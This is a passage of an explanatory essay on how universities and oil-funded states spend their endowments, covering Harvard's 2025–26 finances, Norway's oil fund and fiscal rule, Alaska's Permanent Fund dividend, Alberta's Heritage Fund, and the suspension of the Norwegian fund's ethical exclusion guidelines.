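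Some of his critics think these motives are good reasons. A blog post that borrowed his title, *Why do universities have endowments?* (2011), argues that a large fund brings prestige, lets a university make believable promises to good professors and persuades alumni to give. All of this helps an individual university, but prestige depends partly on rank, and universities cannot all move up the rankings by saving more.

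The legal scholar Lawrence Solum, quoted in *Private University Endowments* (2008), offers a better defence of endowments. He argues that they give research universities, which produce ideas that nobody can patent, freedom from markets and elections. Rob Reich values the same freedom in foundations. If this freedom is the reason for having an endowment, a university should be willing to spend more from it when its other income is under threat.

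### What universities do after losses

The best evidence on whether trustees are willing comes from a 2014 study by Brown and colleagues in the *American Economic Review*, which compares two theories. If trustees follow Tobin, a market fall should have almost no immediate effect on payouts. If they treat the endowment as insurance, as economists Fischer Black and Robert Merton recommended, payouts should rise when money is short.

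In the 2012 version of the paper, Brown and colleagues used data on about 200 American doctoral universities from 1987 to 2009. They measured each year's investment gain or loss as a share of the university's budget, because a 10% loss matters more to a university that relies more on its endowment. They then compared universities of the same type, public or private, in the same state and year, while allowing for permanent differences between them. In effect, they asked whether Northwestern cut its payout more than the University of Chicago did in years when Northwestern had lost more.

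Universities did the opposite of what the insurance theory predicts. After a loss equal to 10% of the budget, a university's payout rate was 0.17 to 0.19 percentage points lower than its peers' behaviour would suggest. Gains of the same size had little effect on the rate. At the 69 universities whose spending formulas the researchers knew, the payout rate fell 0.47 to 0.57 points below what the formula required. A university with a $1 billion endowment and a payout of $50 million would therefore withhold about $5 million that it would have paid out under its own formula.

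After a loss of that size, the number of tenured and tenure-track professors fell 2.9% relative to similar universities, and a further 6.1% the next year. Universities made comparable cuts to secretaries and maintenance workers, but the number of administrators did not change.

Brown and colleagues tested whether the old law on original dollar values had forced these cuts, but allowing for it barely changed the results. They attribute the cuts to "endowment hoarding", meaning that leaders value the size of the fund for its own sake. They looked at universities whose endowment was within 10% of its value when the current president took office, reasoning that no president wants to leave a smaller fund than they inherited. A loss worth 10% of the budget lowered the payout rate by 0.46 points at these universities and had no significant effect at the others.

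This is strong evidence that universities did not use their endowments as insurance against falling markets, but their motive is less certain. Only 12% of the observations had an endowment close to its value when the president took office. Trustees may also have legitimate reasons to be careful when an endowment has barely grown during a presidency. The losses in the study began in the endowment itself, when selling is least attractive. A university that loses outside income while its investments are booming can much more easily decide to draw on them.

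### Harvard's emergency

Harvard has been in nearly the same position. In April 2025 the Trump administration sent it a list of conditions for keeping federal funding. Harvard refused them, and the government froze more than $2 billion in grants. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the freeze was unlawful, and the government appealed.

Harvard's federal research revenue fell by nearly 20%, to $506 million, in the year to June 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard’s Federal Research Revenue Fell 20 Percent in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The loss of about $120 million was less than 0.2% of Harvard's endowment, which had just grown by more than $11 billion. Harvard spent roughly $400 million from its own resources on research, but its federally sponsored research still shrank by about a third, and its total research spending fell from $1.4 billion to $1.2 billion.

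The endowment could have covered more than this. Harvard has reported in recent years that roughly a fifth of its endowment is free of donors' restrictions. Applying Hansmann's calculation for Yale to a fifth of the $68 billion, with an assumed real return of 4.5%, suggests that this money could maintain its normal 5% payout and also replace all outside research funding, federal or not, for about twelve years. It would then be used up, and Harvard would lose the roughly $700 million a year that it relies on for other things.

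Harvard's leaders had much less money they could spend without drawing on the endowment. Gerstein and Mahajan (2026), in *FAS Unrestricted Reserves Decline Amid Record Fundraising Year*, report that unrestricted reserves at the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Harvard's largest faculty, fell from $207 million in 2023 to $112 million in 2026, partly because the faculty used reserves to support research. The rest would cover a little over three weeks of the faculty's expenses. The faculty also cut staff, and Weiss (2026), in *FAS Reports Financial Stability, But Rising Debt*, says its leaders expect to recoup the cost of severance and consultants within 18 months.

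Smoothing partly explains why an institution would cut staff in a year when its investments returned 27%, though some of this may be hoarding. Under a Yale-type formula, an extra $11 billion in the endowment adds only about $110 million to the first year's spending.

Gifts to Harvard for immediate spending set a record for the second year running, according to *Harvard Current-Use Gifts Rise 9 Percent to Record $684 Million* (Blonigen, 2026). But donors also moved $41 million of earlier current-use gifts into the endowment, which supports Hansmann's view that donors prefer permanence. Gifts and endowment payouts now provide 48% of Harvard's operating revenue. This makes Harvard less dependent on the government but more dependent on donors, as in the nineteenth century. In 2024, when some major donors objected to how Harvard had handled antisemitism on campus, its total gifts fell by $151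 million.

The richest private universities have paid a tax on their investment income since 2017, initially at 1.4%. In May 2025 Tait described proposals to raise the rate to as much as 21%. That July Congress passed a law setting rates of 1.4%, 4% and 8%, depending on the size of the endowment per student. Harvard has well over $2 million per student, so it pays 8%, starting with the financial year that began in July 2026.

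Tobin's formula gives a rough estimate of the cost. If the fund earns 8% and all of it is taxable, the tax lowers the sustainable payout by 0.64 percentage points, from 5% to about 4.4%. On $68 billion, that is about $435 million a year, more than three times the fall in federal research revenue. The actual bill should be smaller in most years, because the tax applies to gains only when Harvard sells the investments. But Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026) already reports that the tax and the lost research money together far exceed the year's surplus.

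Whether Harvard should draw more from its endowment depends mainly on how long these losses last. Campbell, Stein and Wu (2024), in *Economic Budgeting for Endowment-Dependent Universities*, recommend comparing the endowment with the present value of all future costs and revenues, instead of budgeting a year or two at a time. Losing $120 million in a single year is trivial for Harvard, but replacing that amount every year forever would take about $2.4 billion of capital, assuming the endowment could sustain a 5% payout. Covering the tax in the same way would take another $8.7 billion, using the rough figure above. Harvard's leaders expect the pressure to last, calling their challenges "substantial and sustained" in Harvard Gazette's *‘Our focus has been on resiliency.’* (2026). If they are right, even trustees who see the endowment as insurance would have to make some of the cuts, because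 insurance can cover a laboratory's costs during the years it takes to shrink it, but not indefinitely.

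## How sovereign wealth funds leave spending to later governments

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global (GPFG), better known as the Oil Fund, is more than thirty times the size of Harvard's endowment, and no donor has restricted any of it. Each year Norway's parliament, the Storting, decides how much to take out and what to spend it on. Alaska and Alberta also save some of their oil income in public funds, but give later politicians different powers over the money.

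### From oil field to state budget

The Norwegian state earns oil money by taxing oil companies and owning stakes in oil and gas fields. After paying its own costs in the industry, it transfers all of this income to the fund. A 1990 law created the fund, which received its first deposit in 1996.

The Ministry of Finance, as formal owner, sets the investment strategy and asks the Storting to endorse the most important choices, such as keeping 70% of the fund in shares. The central bank, Norges Bank, picks the investments without consulting the ministry. The bank's stock-picking has mattered much less than the ministry's strategy. In a 2026 white paper, the government attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on the market index that the ministry chose.

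Norges Bank must invest the fund abroad. It holds shares in more than 7,000 companies in nearly 70 countries, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), and excludes some companies on ethical grounds. Investing abroad protects Norway's other exporters, because converting all the oil income into kroner would raise the krone's value and make their goods more expensive. It also prevents a minister from using the fund to rescue a Norwegian shipyard. The minister can still request the money through the state budget, where the request competes with spending on schools and hospitals.

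Money leaves the fund only when the Storting passes a budget with more spending than non-oil revenue, and a transfer from the fund covers the gap. In its original budget for 2026, the government expected to pay NOK 521 billion of oil money into the fund and take NOK 452 billion out. It also expected the fund to earn NOK 461 billion in interest and dividends, so Norges Bank could have covered the whole withdrawal without selling assets.

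Once the money reaches the budget, it mixes with ordinary taxes. The fund's official purpose is to help pay for state pensions and to share the oil wealth between generations, but no pensioner has a claim on the fund. The Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* valued the retirement pensions Norwegians had already earned at about NOK 11.5 trillion, a little over half of the fund. The same budget included NOK 85 billion for Ukraine, which nobody drafting the 1990 law could have foreseen.

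In November 2026 the governing Labour Party agreed the 2027 budget with other parties (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026). The deal added NOK 7.4 billion of oil money to the government's proposal. Among many other things, the parties agreed to pay three-quarters of necessary dental costs for people over 75, cut the tax on diesel and offer a monthly public transport pass for NOK 499 in every county.

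Norway saves its oil wealth without deciding what it is for. The law sends all the oil money into the fund, and each parliament chooses only how to spend that year's withdrawal. Edith Marlow's gift to her town council would work in much the same way if a rule limited the council's withdrawals.

### The fiscal rule

Norway has had such a rule since 2001. Under it, the state should, over time, withdraw only the fund's expected return above inflation. The government originally estimated this return at 4% of the fund's value a year. In 2017 it lowered the estimate to 3%, starting with the 2018 budget. *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) credits Jens Stoltenberg, who was then prime minister and is now finance minister, with getting the rule adopted.

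The rule resembles Tobin's formula for universities, but it allows only for inflation, not for costs that rise faster, so the fund may pay for a shrinking share of what the state does. Blöchliger and Jin, in the OECD's 2026 survey of Norway, report official projections in which transfers from the fund fall relative to the economy from around 2030. In the same projections, spending on health and old age rises by about 4% of GDP by 2060.

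The government may withdraw more than 3% in a bad year. The rule applies to the "structural" deficit, which is roughly what the deficit would be if tax receipts and unemployment were normal. If a recession reduces tax receipts, the actual transfer from the fund rises automatically without breaking the rule. The government may also increase spending to fight a recession, and it can spread cuts over several years if the fund suddenly loses value. The finance ministry considers about 2.7% a suitable withdrawal in normal times because it leaves room for these responses.

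The structural figure can differ a lot from the amount transferred from the fund. For 2026, the structural figure was NOK 579 billion, while the planned transfer was NOK 452 billion. Most of the difference came from a change in tax collection that brought extra payments into that year. News reports about how much "oil money" Norway spends usually give the structural figure.

Governments have exceeded the limit several times. They withdrew more than 4% in the first few years, when the fund was small, and again after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2020 they withdrew more than 3% to pay for pandemic measures. In recent years they have stayed below 3%. The Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* puts withdrawals at 2.6% of the fund in 2024, and *The Revised National Budget* puts them at 2.6% for 2025 and 2.7% for 2026.

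Norway's oil fund held NOK 22,014 billion on 30 September 2026 (NRK, *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal*, 2026), or about $2.3 trillion (Jornal Económico, *Noruega*, 2026). The government proposed spending NOK 608.4 billion in 2027, or 2.7% of the fund (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år*, 2026). The November deal raises this to about NOK 616 billion ($64 billion), still about 2.7%. Fund money paid for only 3% of public spending in 2001, according to Blöchliger and Jin. In 2026 the government expected it to pay for about 27% of the state budget.

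### Why a rule without legal force has lasted

Norway's fiscal rule is a political agreement, so a majority in the Storting could legally withdraw a tenth of the fund next year.

The government's white paper correctly cites broad support for the rule among successive governments and parliaments, but this doesn't explain why parties that disagree about much else have kept supporting it.

One reason is that the rule has been fairly easy to obey. According to *Key figures*, published by NBIM, the arm of Norges Bank that runs the fund, its return after inflation and costs averaged 4.3% a year between 1998 and 2025. New oil money also kept coming in. The fund more than doubled in value between the start of 2020 and the start of 2026, so politicians could spend more kroner nearly every year without taking a larger share. Withdrawals rose by half between 2024 and the 2027 deal, from NOK 410 billion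 to NOK 616 billion, but barely changed as a share of the fund.

Overspending would also hurt voters quite quickly. When the economy is near capacity, more public spending pushes up prices, and Norges Bank responds by raising interest rates. Norwegian households have the highest debts in the OECD relative to their income, mostly mortgages, so a careless budget could raise many families' monthly payments before the next election. It is hard to show that this risk restrains politicians, but it gives them a selfish reason to leave money for people who cannot vote yet.

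It also helps that the rule is a single number, which journalists report whenever the government presents a budget and opponents can easily check. And Norway never stopped taxing its people. Ordinary taxes were due to raise more than three times as much as the fund's transfer in 2026, so the state did not need to take extra money from the fund to pay its basic bills.

The IMF credits the framework with steadily turning oil revenue into savings and helping the government stabilise the economy during severe shocks. There is some evidence that it can survive a bad period. Oil prices collapsed in 2014, and in 2016 the state for the first time took more out of the fund than it put in. Even so, the government tightened the rule the next year. But withdrawals were already at around 3% of the fund, so the new limit required no painful cuts.

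The fund has not yet had a long fall in value under the rule. If a crash in share prices cut its value by a third, to about NOK 14,700 billion, a withdrawal of 2.7% would be about NOK 396 billion. That is NOK 220 billion less than in the 2027 deal, a gap of about a tenth of the state's yearly spending. The Storting could close the gap gradually, but if prices did not recover, it would eventually have to raise taxes or cut services by that amount. In early 2025 the fund fell by about a tenth in two months, but it recovered by the summer, before the Storting had to make such a choice.

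This danger grows with the fund. European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management* quotes an estimate that Norway's financial wealth is now about five times the value of its remaining oil and gas. The OECD has recommended another rule to limit public spending as a share of GDP, but Norway has not adopted one. The OECD's advice seems right, because a rule that lets spending rise with the stock market makes it easy to promise services that a smaller fund could not pay for.

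### Alaska locks up the capital

Alaska relies more on law. In 1976 its voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund. The state may use this capital only for investments that produce income. Two-thirds of each house of the legislature and then a majority of voters would have to agree to remove the protection.

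The amendment leaves the earnings to the legislature, which can spend them by a simple majority from a separate account, the Earnings Reserve. Since 1982, legislators have used part of the earnings to pay a yearly dividend to nearly every resident. A formula in state law sets the dividend at roughly half of the fund's average yearly earnings over five years, divided by the number of recipients. Legislators followed this formula until 2015.

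By then the fall in oil prices had left Alaska with a large budget deficit. The state had abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no sales tax, so it had few other sources of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which reduced each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the formula entitled residents to the full amount.

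In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), Alaska's supreme court ruled against the plaintiffs. The state constitution generally forbids legislators to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for deposits into the fund but not for dividends. The legislature must therefore approve money for the dividend every year, as it does for schools or roads, and the governor can veto it.

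In 2018 the legislature passed a law limiting total withdrawals, currently to 5% of the fund's average value over five years. Legislators now have to divide this money between the dividend and public services. They could repeal the limit by a simple majority, but they have kept to it so far.

Alaska's Permanent Fund started with a deposit of $734,000 and was worth $91.9 billion in mid-2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The $3.8 billion it provided that year made up about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) reports a withdrawal of $4.0 billion for the following year's budget and dividend. Nearly 600,000 residents qualified for a 2026 dividend of $1,000 and another $200 for energy costs, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000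 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The old dividend formula is still law, and Keithley (2026) estimates in *The Friday column* that it would have paid each qualifying resident about $3,900.

The constitution protects the capital in dollars but not against inflation, a weakness it shares with the old American law on university endowments. Legislators can correct for this by moving earnings into the protected part, but Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that they transferred nothing for the second year running. At 3% inflation, the protected capital would lose about 6% of its buying power in two years. The earnings they didn't transfer stay in the fund, but a simple majority can still spend them.

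### Alberta stopped saving

Alberta also set up its Heritage Savings Trust Fund in 1976, but through an ordinary law. At first the province saved 30% of its oil and gas revenue. In 1982 it began using the fund's investment income for general government spending, and in 1983 it halved the share of revenue it saved. It stopped regular deposits in 1987, after a collapse in oil prices had pushed the budget into deficit.

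The fund held more than C$12 billion in 1987 and less than C$18 billion in 2020. Prices roughly doubled in those years, so the fund lost at least a quarter of its buying power. Successive governments acted within the fund's rules but chose to use oil revenue to fund services and keep taxes low, and the province still has no sales tax of its own.

Alaska suffered from the same collapse in oil prices, but its constitution required it to keep depositing a quarter of its royalties in the fund. This rule probably mattered more than the protection of existing capital, since Alberta's politicians mostly left the old capital alone but stopped adding to it.

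Alberta is now trying to save again. The province has promised to keep all of the fund's income invested and set a goal of C$250 billion by 2050 (Government of Alberta, *Alberta delivers another budget surplus!*, 2026). It expects the fund to pass C$36 billion this financial year (Government of Alberta, *Q2 update*, 2026). To reach the goal, the fund would then have to grow by nearly 9% a year for 23 years, counting both returns and new deposits. Several future governments would have to keep the promise, although they are not obliged to.

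They will be tempted to break it when oil prices fall. In February 2026 the province forecast a deficit of C$9.4 billion. By August it expected a C$2 billion surplus, and the Government of Alberta's *Q1 update* (2026) attributes most of the change to higher oil prices. In November it raised the surplus forecast to C$8.5 billion. If the forecast worsened by as much, a finance minister would be strongly tempted to spend the fund's income.

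### What each majority can reach

| | Norway | Alaska | Alberta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value | NOK 22,014 billion | $91.9 billion | Over C$32 billion |
| Share of oil income saved | All of it, before withdrawals | At least 25% of royalties | No fixed share since 1987 |
| What a simple majority can spend | The whole fund | The earnings | The whole fund |
| Latest yearly withdrawal | About 2.7% | About 4.4% | None |
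| Regular payment to citizens | None | $1,000 in 2026, plus $200 for energy | None |

Norway has saved more per resident than Alaska, even though Alaska's fund has stronger legal protection. Blöchliger and Jin put the savings at about $370,000 per resident in Norway, $125,000 in Alaska and roughly C$6,500 in Alberta. These figures are not a fair test of the rules, because the three places had different amounts of oil and took different shares of the profits. But Norway's experience shows that a fund can grow very large even though any majority could empty it, at least where the state has other taxes and the parties agree on a limit.

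Alberta shows how much depends on those conditions. Its legislature has the same legal power over its fund as the Storting has over Norway's, but Alberta used oil revenue in place of taxes that Norway kept collecting. When the revenue fell, it was easier to stop saving than to cut public services.

### Do dividends protect a fund or consume it?

Jay Hammond, Alaska's governor when the dividend began, hoped it would give residents a reason to defend the fund against politicians. For a long time it seemed to work. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget, after paying dividends and protecting the fund from inflation, and about 83% said no. Legislators spent almost none of the earnings on ordinary government until 2018.

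This is good evidence that the dividend protected the earnings from other uses, but not that it protected the capital, which the constitution already protected. Norway's fund has grown without a dividend, so a fund does not need one to survive. Alberta lacked Alaska's constitutional deposits and Norway's taxes as well as a regular dividend, though it is sometimes cited as a warning of what happens without a dividend. Three cases are too few to show how much difference a dividend would have made there.

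Critics reply that a dividend also spends the fund. Paying $3,900 to nearly 600,000 people would have cost about $2.3 billion in 2026, more than half of the $4.0 billion withdrawal. To pay that and keep public services at their current level without raising taxes, legislators would have had to withdraw about $5.7 billion, or 6% of the fund. The fund could sustain that only if it earned 6% a year above inflation, which is optimistic.

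Keithley, who campaigns for the full dividend, argues that the state should find the money elsewhere. A smaller dividend works like a tax that takes the same amount from everyone. Paying each person $1,200 instead of $3,900 costs a family of four $10,800, which is more than a fifth of a $50,000 income but only about 2% of a $500,000 one. Keithley quotes the Alaskan economist Matthew Berman, who called the cut "the most regressive tax ever proposed". In a later column, Keithley adds that the richest fifth of American households averaged about $10,200 in investment and property income in 2024, compared with about $1,300 for the middle fifth. For many Alaskans, the dividend is their main investment income.

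That is a strong argument for an income tax instead of a smaller dividend, but it concerns who should pay for government, not whether the fund is safe. The dividend threatens the fund when politicians promise both large payments and low taxes. In 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore the full dividend and pay back what residents had lost since 2016. The legislature refused to exceed its withdrawal limit to pay for this, so the dividend has shrunk instead of the fund.

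On balance, the dividend protected the Alaska fund's earnings only while the state had plenty of oil money. It has not consumed the capital, mainly because the constitution forbids that. Its weakness as a safeguard is that residents have a larger stake in this year's payment than in the fund's long-term value. For example, a resident who plans to leave in five years gains from a larger dividend now and loses nothing if the fund is smaller in 2060.

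## Ethical limits on Norway's fund and who decides them

Norway's oil fund belongs to citizens who disagree about whether it is wrong to profit from alcohol, weapons or oil itself. The fund has still had a common ethical code since 2004, and an independent Council on Ethics to apply it to individual companies. In November 2025 parliament suspended the Council's power to recommend selling shares, and in October 2026 a government committee proposed not restoring it.

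### How a divided country agreed on a code

When the first money arrived in 1996, the fund had no ethical rules of its own. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg recalled in an October 2025 speech, printed in Stortinget's parliamentary record, *Stortingstidende* (2025), that the government had relied on buying only on recognised stock exchanges in countries with good company law, most of them close trading partners. This no longer seemed enough once Norwegians learned that the fund owned shares in a Singaporean company that made landmines, which Norway had helped to ban.

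In 2002 the government asked a committee led by the law professor Hans Petter Graver to draft ethical guidelines for the fund, and the committee reported the next year. It could not exclude every company that someone objected to, because teetotallers would object to brewers, pacifists to arms makers and climate campaigners to oil companies. Letting each new majority draw up its own list would have made the fund a tool of party politics.

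The committee looked instead for values that had long had broad support in Norway. It drew on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different beliefs accept the same rule for their own reasons. A Lutheran and a socialist may disagree about why forced labour is wrong, but both can support a rule against profiting from it.

Long-standing national policy and the treaties Norway had signed helped show which values passed this test. The newspaper Klassekampen reprinted the committee's passage on nuclear weapons beside an editorial by Skurdal (2026), *Slaget står i Ap*. The committee noted that Norway had always kept nuclear weapons off its soil in peacetime and had worked for disarmament for five decades. It accepted that the nuclear powers held their weapons lawfully, but attributed this to special historical reasons. It could therefore oppose investing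 in such weapons without relying on its members' private opinions.

The resulting code gave the fund two ethical obligations. It must create lasting financial value for present and future generations, and it must avoid companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms. In 2021 every party on the Storting's finance committee endorsed both obligations. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance (2025) calls them equally important in *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework*.

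Because the code was meant to reflect a consensus among Norwegians, it leaves out contested causes, which is why the fund can still own breweries. But this also makes the code only as stable as Norwegian opinion. People whom the fund's companies may harm, such as villagers living beside a mine in Indonesia, had no say in it, although the treaties protect some of their interests.

### Products and conduct

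The fund's product criteria cover tobacco, recreational cannabis, coal and certain weapons, including nuclear ones. A company that makes a banned product is excluded almost automatically. The conduct criteria cover human rights abuses, violations in war, severe environmental damage, greenhouse gas emissions, financial crime, sales of weapons to certain states and other particularly serious violations.

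The fund may exclude companies for bad conduct but is not required to. It may therefore keep a clothing company with bad working conditions, although it must exclude a cigarette maker even if its working conditions are excellent. The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* explains that the preferred course was engagement, which means trying to change a company by talking to its managers and voting at its meetings. Investigating every company would also have been impossible.

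Even the product criteria can be hard to apply. A nuclear weapon has hundreds of specially made components, and excluding every firm that supplies any of them would be nearly impossible. In 2017 the Council hired a weapons expert to help it decide which parts mattered. It also had to consider whether a submarine that carries nuclear missiles counts as part of the weapon, a question that eventually went to the politicians.

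In conduct cases, the main difficulty is usually the word "contribute", because the abuser is often a government or a supplier. According to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*, the Graver Committee thought an investor could be complicit only if the abuse was reasonably foreseeable and had a systematic or causal link to the company's operations. A second committee, led by Ola Mestad, reported in 2020 that "contribute" should have its ordinary meaning rather than the meaning of criminal complicity. It also widened the term slightly to include abuses in a company's supply chain. The threshold remained high, but a looser link could be enough for very grave and foreseeable abuses.

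To judge how closely a company is linked to an abuse, the Council asks how much the abuse depends on the company's product, whether the supply is regular, and whether the company has adapted the product for the conflict. If a manufacturer sells an army ten ordinary trucks once, through a dealer, and the army later uses one in a massacre, the link is weak, since the army could have used any truck and the manufacturer could hardly have known. The link is strong if the manufacturer instead spends years supplying and servicing armoured trucks for a unit known for massacres.

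### From a news report to a sale

Until November 2025, a typical conduct case might begin with a news report that a factory was taking migrant workers' passports. The Council uses two monitoring services to search for such reports, one covering products and the other conduct. It also receives tips from organisations and individuals, and surveys industries where it expects problems. It had nine staff at the start of 2025 and a budget of NOK 20.3 million for the year, less than NOK 3,000 for each company in the fund. It therefore gives priority to cases that are serious, closely linked to the company and likely to continue.

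The staff wrote to the company with questions, talked to experts and sometimes paid consultants to inspect the factory. If the answers were bad enough, the staff sent the company a draft recommendation and invited it to comment, and many companies then asked for a meeting. The Council's five members then advised Norges Bank, the central bank, whose executive board could exclude the company, put it under observation, normally for four years, or engage with it as a shareholder. Until 2015 the finance ministry made this decision. Moving it to the central bank put some distance between politicians and individual companies.

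Most cases never got that far. The Council closed 174 of the 261 cases it opened in 2025 without recommending anything, and only eight led to a recommendation to exclude that year. The Council's own figures for 2015–2025 look like this:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases assessed | Over 1,000 |
| Companies excluded on the Council's advice | 88 |
| Companies placed under observation | 23 |
| Companies chosen for engagement | 10 |
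| Exclusions revoked | 20 |
| Coal exclusions without the Council's advice | 65 |

In roughly one in seven of the cases in which it acted on the Council's advice, Norges Bank took a different and usually milder course than the Council had recommended. It put under observation seven companies that the Council had wanted to exclude, and it chose engagement for ten others, an option the Council was not allowed to recommend.

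Exclusion was not permanent, and the Council on Ethics reviewed the excluded companies every year. The fund sold its Walmart shares in 2006 over the company's treatment of workers, and the Council later recommended readmitting Walmart after concluding that the grounds for exclusion no longer existed.

These figures depend on what the Council could find out. More than half of the companies in the fund are Asian, but Asian companies made up only 29% of those the Council assessed in 2025. This is partly because commercial monitoring services concentrate on large Western companies, which matter most to their other customers. Consultants also cannot always inspect the worst workplaces safely. A company that mistreats its workers in a country without a free press therefore has a better chance of staying in the fund.

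After the fund had sold the shares, the Council published its full reasoning, which was often the result of months or years of investigation. According to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*, the Council's work became a guide for hundreds of other investors. Much of the system's influence came from guiding those investors, since selling shares on the open market only transfers them to another buyer and takes no money away from the company.

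### A longer list of grounds for exclusion

The Storting and the finance ministry extended the code twice in the decade before the suspension. In 2016 they added coal companies and power producers that based more than 30% of their business on coal. In 2019 they added absolute limits to cover companies that burned or mined a lot of coal but had even larger businesses elsewhere. Norges Bank could exclude these companies without asking the Council. By the end of 2025 coal had become the most common ground for exclusion.

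A conduct criterion for companies with unacceptable greenhouse gas emissions was also added in 2016. At first, only the Council was responsible for finding such companies. From 2022, Norges Bank could act without the Council, which stopped dealing with climate cases.

The broader 2021 changes allowed exclusion of companies that sell arms to states that use them in serious and systematic violations of the laws of war, widened the corruption criterion to other financial crime, and barred investment in producers of recreational cannabis. They also settled the question about submarines by covering vehicles built to deliver nuclear weapons, which the Council had not previously considered sufficient grounds for exclusion. The Storting supported this unanimously. Of the 88 exclusions on the Council's advice between 2015 and 2025, 13 resulted from these additions to the code.

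Neither revision removed a ground for exclusion. At the same time, more of the Council's work concerned wars. Companies linked to Myanmar, the West Bank, Sudan or Ukraine account for almost a quarter of its successful recommendations to exclude or observe since 2015.

### What exclusions have cost

Until recently the code had cost the fund little. In figures published around 2020, Norges Bank estimated that exclusions had lowered the return on the share index the fund follows by only a few hundredths of a percentage point a year since 2006. The product bans had reduced the return, mostly because tobacco and defence shares did well, while the conduct exclusions had slightly raised it.

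A hundredth of a percentage point of annual return on the fund's present shareholdings is worth about NOK 1.5 billion, but that is less than 0.3% of what the Storting plans to spend from the fund in 2027. The gain from conduct exclusions may well have been luck, since it depended on a few dozen companies, and it doesn't show that badly behaved companies generally make poor investments.

In his October speech to the Storting, Stoltenberg said the seven most valuable companies in the fund, most of them American technology firms, made up 16% of its shareholdings. Without them, he said, the fund would have been NOK 1,140 billion, or more than 5%, smaller after five years.

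The fund had never excluded those companies, so this estimate does not measure what the code had cost. It also overstates the expected cost of a future exclusion. The seven are the largest companies partly because their shares rose so much in those five years, so calculating the effect of excluding them afterwards is bound to show a big loss. An investor who had dropped the seven largest companies in 2020 would have dropped a somewhat different list.

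The figure does show how much the fund's results had come to depend on a few companies. Selling a Malaysian plantation company would barely affect its return, but if it had to sell Microsoft, its return could be well above or below the world market's in any year.

### Caterpillar and the suspension

The crisis began with news reports during the war in Gaza about the fund's holdings in Israeli companies, including Bet Shemesh Engines, which makes parts for jet engines. On 5 August 2025 the finance ministry asked Norges Bank to review its Israeli investments within about two weeks, according to European Pensions' *Norway urges GPFG to review Israeli investments* (2025).

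The fund was already selling its shares in Israeli companies. It held 33 of them at the end of August, down from 76 at the end of 2023. At most eight of the companies were dropped through ethical exclusions. The rest were ordinary sales, which Norges Bank may make to reduce financial risk without publishing the kind of reasoning the Council does.

On 18 August the fund announced that it would exclude six more companies but did not name them (Asianet Newsable, 2025). Five turned out to be Israeli banks, and the sixth was Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery. The Council had concluded that Israeli authorities were using Caterpillar bulldozers in the widespread unlawful destruction of Palestinian property, and had "no doubt" that this use violated international humanitarian law extensively and systematically.

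The Trump administration said it was "troubled" by the fund's divestment from Caterpillar and raised it with the Norwegian government. Senator Lindsey Graham suggested punishing Norway with tariffs and visa revocations. Stoltenberg replied that Norges Bank's board had made the decision independently and that it was not political (Construction Briefing, *Trump administration ‘troubled’ by Norway wealth fund’s divestment from Caterpillar*).

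That was true, but it gave the government little control over what might happen next. Francesca Albanese, the UN's special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, had named Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon in a report on companies linked to the occupation. Earlier in the year, the Council had disclosed that it was investigating several technology companies. If selling bulldozers counted as contributing to abuses, selling cloud computing to the same army might too. Tollersrud reports that Stoltenberg saw this as an imminent danger.

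On 23 October Stoltenberg asked the Storting to review the code. He argued that a fund could hardly remain a global index fund, which roughly follows the whole market, if it could not own the world's largest companies. He also said that civilian and military technology had become hard to separate because armies now use the same software and cloud services as everyone else.

On 4 November, the Storting voted 85 to 17 to suspend the guidelines, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. Parliament also told the government to keep the fund broadly diversified and aim for the highest return at an acceptable risk, according to the pensions magazine IPE. On 7 November the finance ministry issued interim rules, and the government appointed a nine-member review committee under Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank.

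Under the interim rules, the Council still investigates companies using the old criteria and threshold, but it sends Norges Bank a "risk assessment" instead of a recommendation. The bank can talk to the company, vote its shares or sell them under its ordinary investment mandate. It can't formally exclude any more companies or place them under observation. The Council keeps its risk assessments secret but still publishes its recommendations to lift old exclusions.

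The change also affected cases that were nearly finished. Norges Bank had published decisions on only eight of the Council's nineteen recommendations from 2025, and any recommendations it had not yet decided on became confidential. Fouche reported for Reuters in May 2026 that no divestments had followed the suspension.

Stoltenberg defended the arrangement in a March 2026 letter that the Norwegian Ministry of Finance published as *UN Working Group on the issue of human rights and transnational corporations* (2026). He pointed out that Norges Bank must still respect Norway's obligations under international law, and sell shares if necessary. He had also told the bank to take extra care in countries where war could quickly change investment conditions.

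Some opposition politicians thought the real motive was fear of President Trump. More than half of the fund's assets are in the United States, and these politicians believed the authorities there might seize them. The government firmly denied this, but officials did worry about foreign reactions in general. Ida Wolden Bache, the governor of Norges Bank, said in a speech quoted in Devdiscourse's *Norway's wealth fund grapples with conflicting ethics expectations at home and abroad* that some practices might raise confidence in the fund at home while weakening its position abroad. The government's white paper *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) warned that other countries might see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and react accordingly.

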